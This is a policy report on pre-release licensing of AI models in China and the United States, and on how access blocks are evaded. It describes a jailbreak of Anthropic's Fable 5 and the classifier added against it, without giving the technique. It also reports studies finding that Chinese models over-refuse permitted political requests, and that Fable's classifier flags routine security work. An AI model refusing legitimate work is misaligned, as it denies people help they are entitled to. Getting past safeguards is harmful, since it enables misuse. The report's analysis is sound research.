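The rules for on-device models help explain why the partner matters. A company that follows the 2025 standard has to install a filter on the phone that checks generated text against a list of keywords, update the list whenever the phone is online, and keep safety logs that can be uploaded or exported. Alibaba already maintains such lists for its own services, while Apple, without a partner, would have had to build and defend a political filtering system in its own name.

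This is a large concession compared with the blocks described earlier. Apple accepted a different supplier for the core of a product and waited almost two years for permission. It risked losing a market worth tens of billions of dollars a year, and few other governments control access to one that large. Apple changed suppliers only for Chinese users and kept its partnership with OpenAI elsewhere.

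### Political refusals in Chinese models

In February 2026, Pan and Xu's *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* compared four Chinese models with five from elsewhere on 145 questions about Chinese politics. The subjects came from Human Rights Watch reports, Wikipedia pages blocked in China and events censored on Chinese social media. The Chinese models refused 30 to 60 per cent of the questions and the others 0 to 3 per cent, according to a summary by CEIAS, a Central European institute that studies Asia. When the Chinese models did answer, their replies were shorter and more often inaccurate.

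The gap narrowed on less sensitive questions, so general differences in technology or quality cannot fully explain it. But Pan and Xu wrote the questions in June 2023 and tested models as old as GPT-3.5, so the percentages may not hold for current models.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, used a more precise design, giving ten models the same request several times while varying one feature, such as whether a protest would be in China, a foreign democracy or an invented country. Chinese models refused much more often when the request was about China. They were also more likely to refuse help with organising people than with expressing an opinion, even when the planned event was peaceful and supported the government. This fits earlier research on Chinese social media, where censors often left criticism alone but removed posts that could lead people to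 organise.

The models were less discriminating than the censors, however, and also refused some criticism that involved no organising. Liu and colleagues suggest that this is because developers risk punishment for letting forbidden content through, which makes refusing too much the less risky mistake. Any licence that punishes only one kind of error, even one written purely for safety, would create the same incentive. China's 5 per cent limit on wrongful refusals is supposed to counter this, but it applies to a bank of questions that the company itself writes.

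Neither study can separate the effect of registration from the effect of training data. Liu and colleagues state that a model's country of origin reflects its legal environment as well as its data, architecture and training choices. Their comparisons within each model show which requests it treats as sensitive, but not why.

Training data clearly has some effect on a model's answers. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *'Multi-part case study on China's media' finds that AI models can't hallucinate* that researchers found GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers friendlier to Beijing in Chinese than in English. These American models never went through China's filing process, so the most likely cause is the Chinese text they learned from, much of which comes from state media or has passed through censorship. But a friendlier tone is different from refusing a third of all questions, and it is hard to see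 how biased text alone would teach a model not to help organise a pro-government rally. Deliberate training or filtering is a more likely cause of these refusals.

Even so, the developer may have been responding to censorship laws that would apply without any filing. The two causes also overlap, because the standard requires companies to filter their training data. A better test would compare the same model before and after its review, or the version a company files in China with the one it sells abroad. Only the CAC and the companies have the records to do this.

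### Severe risks

None of the 31 risks is about a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, help make a biological weapon or escape human control. Some dangerous answers would still count as failures, since instructions for an attack, for example, could fall under terrorism or content prohibited by other laws. The standard also partly protects the model itself, through checks for backdoors, monitoring for malicious inputs and the separation of training computers from those that serve users.

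The pass marks are poorly suited to catching rare but very serious dangers. The smallest permitted refusal bank has 500 questions, of which as few as 20 need to be about terrorism. A random sample of 300 would contain about 12 of those. A model that answered all 12 and refused everything else would have a refusal rate of 96 per cent, above the pass mark. Officials who try the model themselves might notice this, but everyone Bit Wise interviewed expected the officials' tests to concentrate on content.

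Refusing a question also doesn't show that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Liu and colleagues found that the models that refused the most political requests were not the hardest to trick with rewording. The same could be true of requests about weapons, so a high refusal rate offers limited protection against a determined user.

Official interest in these dangers has grown outside the filing system. In September 2025 a government-backed committee updated China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which discusses loss of control and the misuse of AI to make weapons but is only guidance and sets no pass mark. The standard that took effect two months later had dropped even the general warning in TC260-003. In July 2026 China's planning agency called for faster work on a national AI law, and new rules on chatbots that imitate human companions came into force, according to Merits & Tree. As of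 December 2026, developers still don't appear to have to test for cyber, biological or loss-of-control dangers to complete a filing.

### Regulatory capacity and political control

Sheehan has argued since the early days of the register that it gives officials useful practice. Sheehan and Du (2022) described it as one of the first attempts to find out whether a regulator can gain real insight into how algorithms work. Sheehan (2024), in a report for the Carnegie Endowment, called it a cornerstone of China's AI governance. On this view, the staff, the procedures and the companies' habit of handing over a model before launch matter more than the subject of today's test. The CAC could add a question about pathogens to its existing process, whereas most governments would have to build a process first.

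In a December 2025 summary, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the standards as reflecting the leadership's concern that AI might produce content the Communist Party finds objectionable. CSET also doubts how closely companies follow the rules while they rush to release new models.

The evidence supports CSET's view of the system's present purpose. The system's scope depends on influence over public opinion, the first group of risks it lists begins with subversion, and its exemption for private use leaves out the laboratories where loss of control might begin. But it also provides the clearest evidence so far that requiring approval before release can change a model. Indonesia obtained names and contact details from companies and Italy obtained privacy notices, while Chinese officials can send a developer back to retrain its model until they are satisfied with its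 answers.

Sheehan assumes that this power would carry over to severe risks, and part of it probably would. Officials could demand access and delay a launch in the same way. But their experience is in reading models' answers and deciding whether they are acceptable. Testing for dangerous capabilities takes different skills, and it would have to cover updates and models that the public never sees. According to one of Bit Wise's lawyers, the CAC was already struggling with the number of filings in 2024, when the list held fewer than 200 models.

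## How the United States halted and released frontier models in 2026

Chinese officials withhold chatbots from release under a written procedure that applies to the whole industry. In June 2026, the United States instead took two models off the market worldwide by sending a letter to one company, Anthropic. Ten days earlier, President Donald Trump had signed an executive order that disclaimed any mandatory licence for AI models.

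### Executive Order 14409

Trump had put off an earlier version of the order, saying that he did not want to threaten America's lead over China, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). The version he signed on 2 June, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), deals mostly with defending computer systems against hackers who use AI. Its third section gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for new models. The framework was to work like this:

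- The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications and breaks codes, decides which models count as "covered frontier models". The decision rests on classified tests of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks.
- A developer can ask whether a model it is still building qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
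- The government and the developer choose those partners together.

Under the order, the 30 days come before release to trusted partners, so the public could wait much longer. News reports often describe them as coming before general release. The tests cover only cyberattacks, so a model that gave excellent help with a pathogen could fall below the threshold.

The disclaimer applies only to the third section. It says that nothing "in this section" authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", so officials can't use that section as the legal basis for a licence. But the disclaimer doesn't stop them from using another law, and a later section preserves departments' existing powers, one of which the Commerce Department soon used.

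### The letter of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software. US officials, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had helped test Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours before the launch. Anthropic says the government explicitly approved the release, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026).

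Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic about it. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned it during a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did the same day.

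The next day the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. According to IAPP, a senior official told Politico that the administration had spent hours "begging" Anthropic to cooperate and turned to export controls only when that failed. A source familiar with Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the company had received no earlier sign that the government considered Fable a threat to national security. Both accounts could be true, since everything happened within about a day.

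The letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Washington time. It required a licence before the company could export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to Bloomberg (2026). American export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export". The letter therefore covered a bank in Toronto, a Canadian student in Boston and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

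Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. They were offline by 10 pm, less than five hours after the letter arrived. Anthropic's older models stayed available.

### The government's reasons

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds the letter gave. One is a power in a 2018 statute to put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a rule that lets Commerce demand a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Lutnick wrote that officials feared the models could reach such services, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*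 (2026).

The letter didn't explain what had convinced them, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reported that when a member asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler pointed to another Commerce office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI tests frontier models for the government. Commerce does not appear to have published any assessment from before the letter.

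Officials gave journalists other reasons too. A source told Albergotti that the White House acted partly because it suspected that a group linked to China had already gained access to Mythos (*White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, 2026). Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to an approved list of 111 with access to Mythos, including a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. An official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security systems, perhaps within weeks (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026).

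These reasons call for different remedies. Better safeguards would address a jailbreak, and a shorter customer list would address a leak to China. If the problem was that government computers were not ready, the remedy was delay, and almost any pretext would have been enough.

The legal grounds were weak. Mayer Brown calls it novel to treat an AI model as an item under export law, and just as novel to treat access to one as an export. Fable's users send it questions over the internet and never receive the model itself. The bureau had said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely in this way is not an export. The military-intelligence rule concerns particular countries, but the letter applied to foreigners from every country.

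One possible defence is that the exports were the model's answers, which do reach the user. But according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, the letter named only the models and didn't specify any controlled item that the answers would contain. Commerce could instead have put a category of models on its public list of controlled goods. Mayer Brown suggests a similar approach, with technical limits that every developer could read.

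Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the letter. No court appears to have ruled before Commerce withdrew the controls. A halt that lasts less than three weeks will usually end before a judge can decide whether it was lawful.

### How the models came back

Mythos 5 returned first, although it had fewer safeguards. In a letter on 26 June, Lutnick wrote that talks with Anthropic had "yielded significant progress" and that appropriate safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to the organisations listed in the letter's annex, their foreign staff or its own foreign staff. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. Returning Mythos 5 first makes sense if officials were worried about who had access, because they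 could check its short list of users by name but couldn't do that for Fable's users.

Commerce withdrew all the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Lutnick cited a new evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, and wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) noted that it was not immediately clear which changes had persuaded the government. Fable 5 was available again on 1 July.

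### What the halt obtained

The only technical change anyone has described is a new classifier, a smaller AI system that watches a conversation and stops the main model from answering when a request looks dangerous. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99 per cent of cases. When it blocks a request, Fable passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and tells the user.

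The change applied to users everywhere, unlike the privacy notices that OpenAI wrote for Italians. It also made Fable less useful. Anthropic admits that the classifier flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, but does not say how many more. Defenders of computer systems ask many of the same questions as attackers, and some defenders had already complained that Fable refused routine security work.

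The classifier seems to have removed little danger, because an attacker could have used other models to get what Amazon's researchers got from Fable. Anthropic gave other models the tests from Amazon's report, and Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same software flaws. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do that too, including its small and cheap Claude Haiku 4.5.

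Anthropic had an interest in this result, but others agreed with much of it. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* says the capabilities in the report were, by all accounts, not cutting-edge. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic. Anthropic says CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong.

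The government's best reply is that a jailbreak matters because it might lead to worse ones. Amazon's researchers got past a safeguard within days of the launch, and CyberScoop reports that officials took this as a sign that jailbreaks giving access to Fable's more dangerous abilities would soon follow. The finding about weaker models doesn't refute this, because it covers only what the researchers obtained, not what a more determined group could have obtained by building on their method.

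Anthropic's answer depends on how it sets its classifiers. They block clearly dangerous requests, possibly dangerous ones and, as a wide safety margin, many that are probably harmless. A jailbreak can therefore succeed only on requests that are probably harmless, as Anthropic says Amazon's did. The worst kind is a "universal" jailbreak, which unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. Nobody had found one for Fable by 30 June, but Anthropic expects that someone eventually will, for its own models or a competitor's. If the government requires that no jailbreak exist, no current model can meet that standard.

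On this evidence, the classifier itself reduced the risk very little. The halt also hindered safety work, because for two weeks the organisations in Project Glasswing could not use Mythos 5 to look for flaws in their own software.

Anthropic's promises to the government may matter more, since they apply to later models. The company promised to give officials earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with Anthropic engineers on hand during the tests. It also promised to tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks and to set aside staff and computing power for joint research. But the published promises include no penalty for breaking them, and Anthropic says the list mixes existing work with new proposals. It had already been working with the government on testing before release for nearly two years.

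Anthropic is also drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to rate how severe jailbreaks are. It would measure how much more a jailbreak lets someone do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attack would still need, and how easily other people could find the method. Amazon's discovery would presumably score very low on the first measure. If a scale like this had been in place on 11 June, the two sides would at least have had definite criteria to argue about.

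### GPT-5.6

While Fable was still offline, two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy, asked OpenAI to limit its imminent release of GPT-5.6. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it opened the model to "a small group of trusted partners" whose names it had shared with the government. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* puts the group at around 20 organisations, all approved by the government. OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including network defenders. The company had accepted the limit because it saw this as the surest way to a broad release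 within weeks.

It was reasonable to worry about the model. In OpenAI's tests on Chromium and Firefox, the strongest version found flaws and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not assemble a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI had already used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on a single Nvidia A100 chip for automated attempts to break the model's safeguards.

CAISI ran further tests, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had approved the release, and OpenAI said it would release the model to the public two days later. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) describes tests and meetings but no change to the model or its safeguards. The government gained about two weeks to examine GPT-5.6 while few people could use it. Those weeks would have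 been valuable if the tests had found something serious, but outsiders cannot tell whether they did.

OpenAI had said it wanted "a repeatable process for future model releases". In August, the administration finalised the framework under the June order but kept the text secret. The framework reportedly exempts some open-weight models, but outsiders cannot check which ones, or what result on the NSA's tests would lead officials to ask for a delay. The Joint Commitment of September added to the promises between government and industry but did not make them law.

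### The NSA and cryptography research

By the end of the year the government was also trying to influence research not tied to a product. According to VandeHei (2026), *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the NSA and CAISI over the summer that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but they thought it plausible that they could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the work.

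Two unnamed people quoted in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report, said that all three companies paused. One of them said that Anthropic had been holding off since October, and Google effectively stopped its research in November. VandeHei is less sure that every company complied.

OpenAI and Anthropic replied publicly in a joint statement on 5 December. They said their researchers had independently found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. The weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies had restricted their internal and public models, but their statement did not announce a pause in research. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that code-breaking was a "huge national security issue" and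 that the government was right to decide who sees such work and when.

The NSA has shown the companies proposals that go further. People in the AI industry might need a US security clearance to do sensitive cryptography, and the NSA would see any significant finding first. Reuters could not establish whether these would become formal requirements, or who would enforce them. The companies employ many foreign researchers, some of whom could lose access to their own results.

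The case for acting early is stronger here than it was with Fable, because nobody can take back a published method for breaking a widely used code, whereas a company can switch off a chatbot that turns out to be dangerous. A licence that applied only when a model went on sale would not have covered this work. Still, the NSA is an awkward supervisor, because it breaks codes itself and can benefit from knowing about a weakness before anyone repairs it.

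Christopher Soghoian, an independent cybersecurity expert, expects the effort to fail because foreign companies will do the research anyway. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," Soghoian told Reuters. One of Reuters' unnamed sources said the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, when some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If those estimates are right, a pause helps only if everyone else uses the few months it provides to replace weak encryption.

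### Was this licensing?

Critics said within days that the controls on Fable amounted to licensing. VandeHei later compared the NSA's scrutiny of unreleased models to "a secret regulatory regime", and wrote that the administration had rejected or pulled back several models. VandeHei gives no source for that claim and doesn't name the models, so it is weak evidence that the practice goes beyond the known cases.

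The White House rejects the description. An official told Axios in July that OpenAI had received no clearance for GPT-5.6: "No such permission is required or granted." The official said that release decisions "rest entirely with the companies" and that any tests or meetings are voluntary. The official also said that the June order bars mandatory licensing, a stronger claim than the wording of the order's disclaimer supports.

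| Case | Legal duty to wait | What the company waited for | Closest term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Yes, on disputed grounds | Withdrawal of the controls | Licence |
| GPT-5.6 | None | An informal go-ahead after tests | De facto licensing |
| Cryptography research | None known | The NSA's decision on new rules | De facto licensing, of research |

Anthropic's models faced an actual licensing requirement, not just a de facto one. The letter told the company to apply for a licence and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The requirement applied only to Anthropic and came after its product was already on sale.

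GPT-5.6 is harder to classify as licensing because OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary. But the government had shut down a competitor two weeks before, which made its request harder to refuse. In July, a congressman asked Kessler what would compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the June order. A procedure that companies follow because they expect an order if they don't is de facto licensing.

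It is also a poor way to run a licence. Under China's system, a developer can at least read the list of 31 risks and the pass marks. OpenAI had no published standard to meet, and Anthropic was ordered to stop three days after receiving what it believed was approval. Christopher Padilla, who oversaw export controls under President George W. Bush, wrote on LinkedIn that the affair illustrated "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking", CyberScoop reported. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, complained that private letters to single companies were replacing rules that apply equally to all. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in statute.

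### Why it took hours

Indonesia took more than five months to get Wikimedia to agree to complete a form. This comparison makes the United States look slightly more effective than it was, because a company can switch off a model faster than it can negotiate, and OpenAI also blocked Italian users soon after Italy's order. But ChatGPT kept working everywhere else, while Fable stopped working worldwide.

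Anthropic's situation differed on every factor that a company weighs when facing a foreign block. It could hardly doubt that the government would act, since the letter was already in force. VPNs could not restore access because the model was off at its source. Anthropic also stood to lose far more than one country's sales. Its headquarters and executives were within reach of American prosecutors, and it had filed to go public at a time when investors valued it at $965 billion. Losing its two best models for a few weeks did the company much less harm than defying the order would have.

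The order that shut down Fable also prevented Anthropic from moving the model to any other country without a licence. Google, by contrast, was able to redirect its Chinese users to Hong Kong in 2010 and continue operating.

The procedure was quick because it excluded most of the people who might have objected. The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but Kessler told Congress that a letter like this one does not need their formal approval. Commerce held no hearing and gave no public notice. Nepal's government issued five notices before it blocked Facebook and the other platforms. With a few weeks' warning, Anthropic might have found a way to check nationality and kept the models running for Americans, which the letter's wording allowed.

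The government found the halt harder to maintain than to impose. Within days it faced the open letter from security experts, a lawsuit, questions from Congress and complaints from allies who had been using Mythos to protect their own systems. Customers could still use Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, so the halt disrupted them less than a ban on every frontier model would have. Anthropic warned that applying the same standard to all developers would stop nearly every new release.

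Commerce's power over Anthropic also did not extend to the company's foreign competitors. While Fable was offline, anyone could still have got the same help from Kimi K2.7 that Amazon's researchers had got from Fable.

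## How blocks are evaded and which models a licence misses

A market state's block only cuts its residents' connection to a service that keeps running abroad, whereas the order on Fable 5 took it offline everywhere. Some residents will find another way to connect. Researchers have measured how many people do this when a government or company restricts access to social media, foreign news or ChatGPT, and the results range from almost nobody to about half of a service's active users.

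### VPN sign-ups in Nepal

The figures in the news usually come from VPN companies. Proton VPN (2026) recorded an 8,000 per cent increase in sign-ups from Nepal after the government blocked 26 platforms in September 2025. Tom's Guide's *Proton VPN sign-ups in Nepal rocket to 8,000% over the baseline* described the surge as a rise in "usage", but someone who signs up and deletes the VPN the next morning counts the same as someone who uses it for a year.

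An 8,000 per cent increase means 81 times the normal number of sign-ups, but Proton did not give the normal number. If 50 people in Nepal sign up on an ordinary day, the surge would bring in about 4,000 a day, or some 20,000 over the five days of the block. That is 0.14 per cent of the country's 14.3 million Facebook users (Tech Policy Press, *Lessons from Nepal on the High Cost of Controlling Online Expression*). If the ordinary number were 1,000 a day, the total would be about 405,000, or nearly 3 per cent. Both totals are too high for Proton because they treat every day as the peak, whereas Tom's Guide reported that the increase started at 500 per cent and took three days to reach 6,000. But Proton is only one of many VPN companies, so its customers are only part of the total number of people who signed up for a VPN.

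These percentages are largest where few people used the service before. Proton reported a 35,000 per cent rise in Afghanistan in 2025, compared with 5,500 per cent in Iran, where heavy censorship had given people reason to get a VPN years earlier. People also sign up because they are frightened. In Cameroon, sign-ups began to rise before the government restricted the internet, and in Venezuela they jumped after American military strikes in January 2026.

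Nepal's platforms came back after less than six days, so most of the new customers no longer needed a VPN to reach them. Proton does not appear to have published how many were still using its VPN a month later. The Internet Society notes that Google's data show a drop in YouTube traffic from Nepal between 6 and 9 September, but a VPN makes a viewer in Kathmandu appear to be in another country. The drop therefore includes both people who stopped watching and people who got round the block.

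### Habit and demand in China

A better method is to compare use of the same service before and after a block. China blocked Instagram on 29 September 2014, during large protests in Hong Kong. Hobbs and Roberts (2017), in *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information*, measured the effect using the location tags that some users add to their posts. They collected 419,279 posts tagged to mainland China from that September and October. Anyone who posted from the mainland after the block must have evaded it.

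The number of people in the sample who posted on an average day fell by 47 per cent, from 6,368 to 3,376. Those who kept posting had received more likes and comments before the block, so they probably had more to lose by stopping. One VPN app rose from 1,229th to 6th among iPhone downloads in China in a single day. Hobbs and Roberts estimate that between 8 and 16 million people evaded the block, but this depends on assumptions about how many users post every day and how many tag their location.

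The 53 per cent figure is probably too high for Instagram users as a whole, because people who post and tag photographs are likely to be more attached to the service than people who only look. The sample also ends after a month, and China made VPNs harder to use that winter.

China's block on Twitter, in place since 2009, shows the effect of blocking over a longer period. By 2014 only about 160,000 people a day were tweeting from the mainland, or 0.026 per cent of its internet users. In Hong Kong, which had no block, the share was about 65 times as high. Many mainlanders had never used Twitter, so the block did not disrupt a habit, and they had a Chinese substitute in Weibo.

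Hobbs and Roberts expect the most evasion when a block is sudden, the service is hard to replace, and the authorities rarely punish evasion. By this reasoning, a government that refuses a new AI model before launch should see less evasion than one that blocks a chatbot people already use at work. People who learn to evade one block can also get around others. After the Instagram block, the new VPN users went on to join Twitter and read blocked Wikipedia pages about Chinese politics. A country that blocked one chatbot over missing paperwork could likewise teach people to reach another it had blocked as dangerous.

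In *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2018) studied 1,800 university students in Beijing, randomly choosing some to receive free tools for bypassing censorship for 18 months while the rest kept their ordinary, censored internet. The researchers could see which foreign sites the students with the tools visited. Nearly half of these students never used the tools. Without further encouragement, fewer than 5 per cent used them to read foreign news, according to *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a summary by the Stanford research centre SCCEI that puts the sample at about 1,400.

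Some students also received four months of encouragement through newsletters about foreign media and news quizzes with small cash prizes. Their average reading time on the Chinese-language site of The New York Times rose from almost nothing to 5.6 minutes a week, and they kept reading foreign news after the prizes stopped. By the end of the experiment, about 23 per cent of the students who had discovered uncensored news this way were paying for access themselves.

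The experiment's subjects were students in Beijing between 2015 and 2017, and a foreign newspaper is less immediately useful to a student than a chatbot that can write an essay. The experiment still explains how a block that can be evaded keeps most people out, because many of them don't want the blocked material enough to look for it, at least until somebody shows it to them.

### ChatGPT in Italy and China

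People who use AI for work have a stronger reason to look for ways around a block. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, studied programmers during Italy's ChatGPT ban. They compared 1,786 users in Italy with 6,407 in Austria and France, using records from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code.

Kreitmeir and Raschky's main finding is that Italian developers' output fell by around 50 per cent in the first two business days of the ban. This figure covers only releases, which are finished versions of software that other people can download, and only users who listed a company or other organisation on their profile. About 2.4 per cent of these users published a release on a typical day, and the ban appeared to lower that by 1.2 percentage points. They found no clear change in three broader measures of these users' activity,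 or in any of the four measures among users who listed no organisation. Because only one of the eight comparisons showed an effect, it may be due to chance.

The difference in releases had disappeared by the next three business days. Kreitmeir and Raschky think the programmers had found ways round the ban. Italians' Google searches about VPNs jumped on the first working day, and use of one part of Tor, a network that hides a user's location, was about 9 per cent higher that week. But the researchers could not see whether any particular programmer had got back into ChatGPT, and some may have finished their delayed releases without it.

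In *Where there's a will there's a way*, Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024) looked for traces of ChatGPT in scientific papers from countries where OpenAI does not offer it. More than 80 per cent of these papers came from China. Early versions of ChatGPT overused words such as "delve". The researchers had ChatGPT polish thousands of abstracts written before its launch and trained a classifier to tell the polished versions from the originals. They then ran the classifier on papers posted online before journal publication. By August 2023, it flagged about 22 per cent of papers from China and 11 per cent of those from countries with legal access.

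Chinese scientists usually publish in a second language, so they gain more from a tool that corrects their English. Bao and colleagues therefore ran a second comparison, limited to Asian countries where English is not an official language. Papers from the restricted countries were still about 2 percentage points more likely to show signs of ChatGPT. But in the first ten weeks after the launch, when ChatGPT was the only major chatbot open to the public, the difference was not significant in either comparison.

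Bao and colleagues conclude that the restriction was ineffective in science. Their evidence shows that many professionals got past it within nine months of the launch. That is a weaker claim, because nobody knows how many Chinese scientists would have used ChatGPT if OpenAI had let them. The classifier also detects only the polishing of abstracts, so the comparison would understate use in countries with access if scientists there used ChatGPT more for other tasks, such as writing code. There appears to be no similar study yet of the 2025 and 2026 blocks on DeepSeek and Grok.

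### Casual and determined users

A company deciding whether to register cares what share of its income it would keep from users who evade a block. A safety regulator needs to know what share of the danger would remain, which can be very different. In an invented example, a chatbot has a million users in a country, and 100 of them want to use it for serious crimes. A block stops 800,000 of the ordinary users but only 10 of the 100, so it cuts use of the chatbot by 80 per cent and the danger by 10 per cent.

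The studies give some reason to expect a pattern like this. The Instagram users with the most to lose stayed, while most Beijing students who had no particular reason to read blocked news didn't bother. Someone prepared to spend weeks on an attack can also spend an afternoon getting access to a model. But this is an inference from people with lawful aims, since none of the four studies observed criminals.

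Small obstacles do prevent some harm. Many of the people who asked Grok to undress a classmate or a colleague were probably acting on impulse and would not have bothered with a VPN. A block may also put off some unskilled attackers, who have a lot to gain from AI. *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, an analysis by the London law firm Mishcon de Reya, reports that Anthropic found evidence of unskilled attackers working at the level of far more capable ones.

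The same law firm points out that Anthropic can see only the misuse of its own models, and that more sophisticated attackers may choose open models or other providers to avoid its monitoring. A further drawback of blocking a well-run service is therefore that it can move attackers to a model running on a private computer, where nobody monitors them. Had they stayed on the service, they might have triggered an alarm, and the company could have closed their accounts and told the police.

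### Open-weight models

An access block can't stop people from using an open-weight model they have already downloaded. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models for the government, explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the developer can no longer monitor users, ban them, improve the safeguards on copies already in circulation or withdraw the model. Users can also remove the safeguards it came with.

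A licence could still prevent the publication of a dangerous model if the home state acted in time. That would have drawbacks, because companies use open-weight models to keep their data private and researchers need them for some kinds of safety work, including AISI's own. If the home state allows publication, other countries can ban the model from app stores and commercial cloud services, but they can't stop people from running it on their own machines.

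How much this matters depends on how capable the open models are. In July 2026 AISI compared two leading Chinese open models with earlier closed models on cyberattacks. One set of tests had 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program. The other used simulated company networks, where a model had to plan and carry out a long attack by itself. One 32-step attack would take a human expert about 20 hours.

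| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model used for comparison | Time between their releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex performed similarly | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | 32-step attack | Claude Opus 4.5 got as far | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 performed similarly | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 32-step attack | Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better | 7 months |

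AISI concluded that open models were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. It treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer of those tests. The simulated networks also had nobody defending them. Safeguards barely slowed the testers. The open models were also cheap, with a long run costing an estimated $1.19 on DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 on Opus 4.5.

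The gap is narrower on some measures. Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, cites an independent evaluation of another Chinese model, Kimi 2.5. The model came out in January 2026 and was competitive on structured security tasks with American models only one or two months older. It was worse at finding and exploiting flaws, the skills a serious attacker would need most.

These figures cover only cyberattacks, and open models could be closer or further behind in biology. They also leave out the largest recent advance, in April 2026, when AISI recorded some of its biggest jumps ever with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. AISI declined to predict whether open models would repeat those jumps. At the earlier pace, an open model would have caught up between August and November. AISI does not appear to have published a newer comparison.

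The gap limits how long a licensing restriction can be useful. If officials keep a closed model's hacking abilities from criminals, the criminals may get similar abilities from an open model about six months later. AISI regards this period as time for defenders to prepare. Sometimes there is no such period. For example, Anthropic found that weaker models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could already do what had led the US government to halt Fable.

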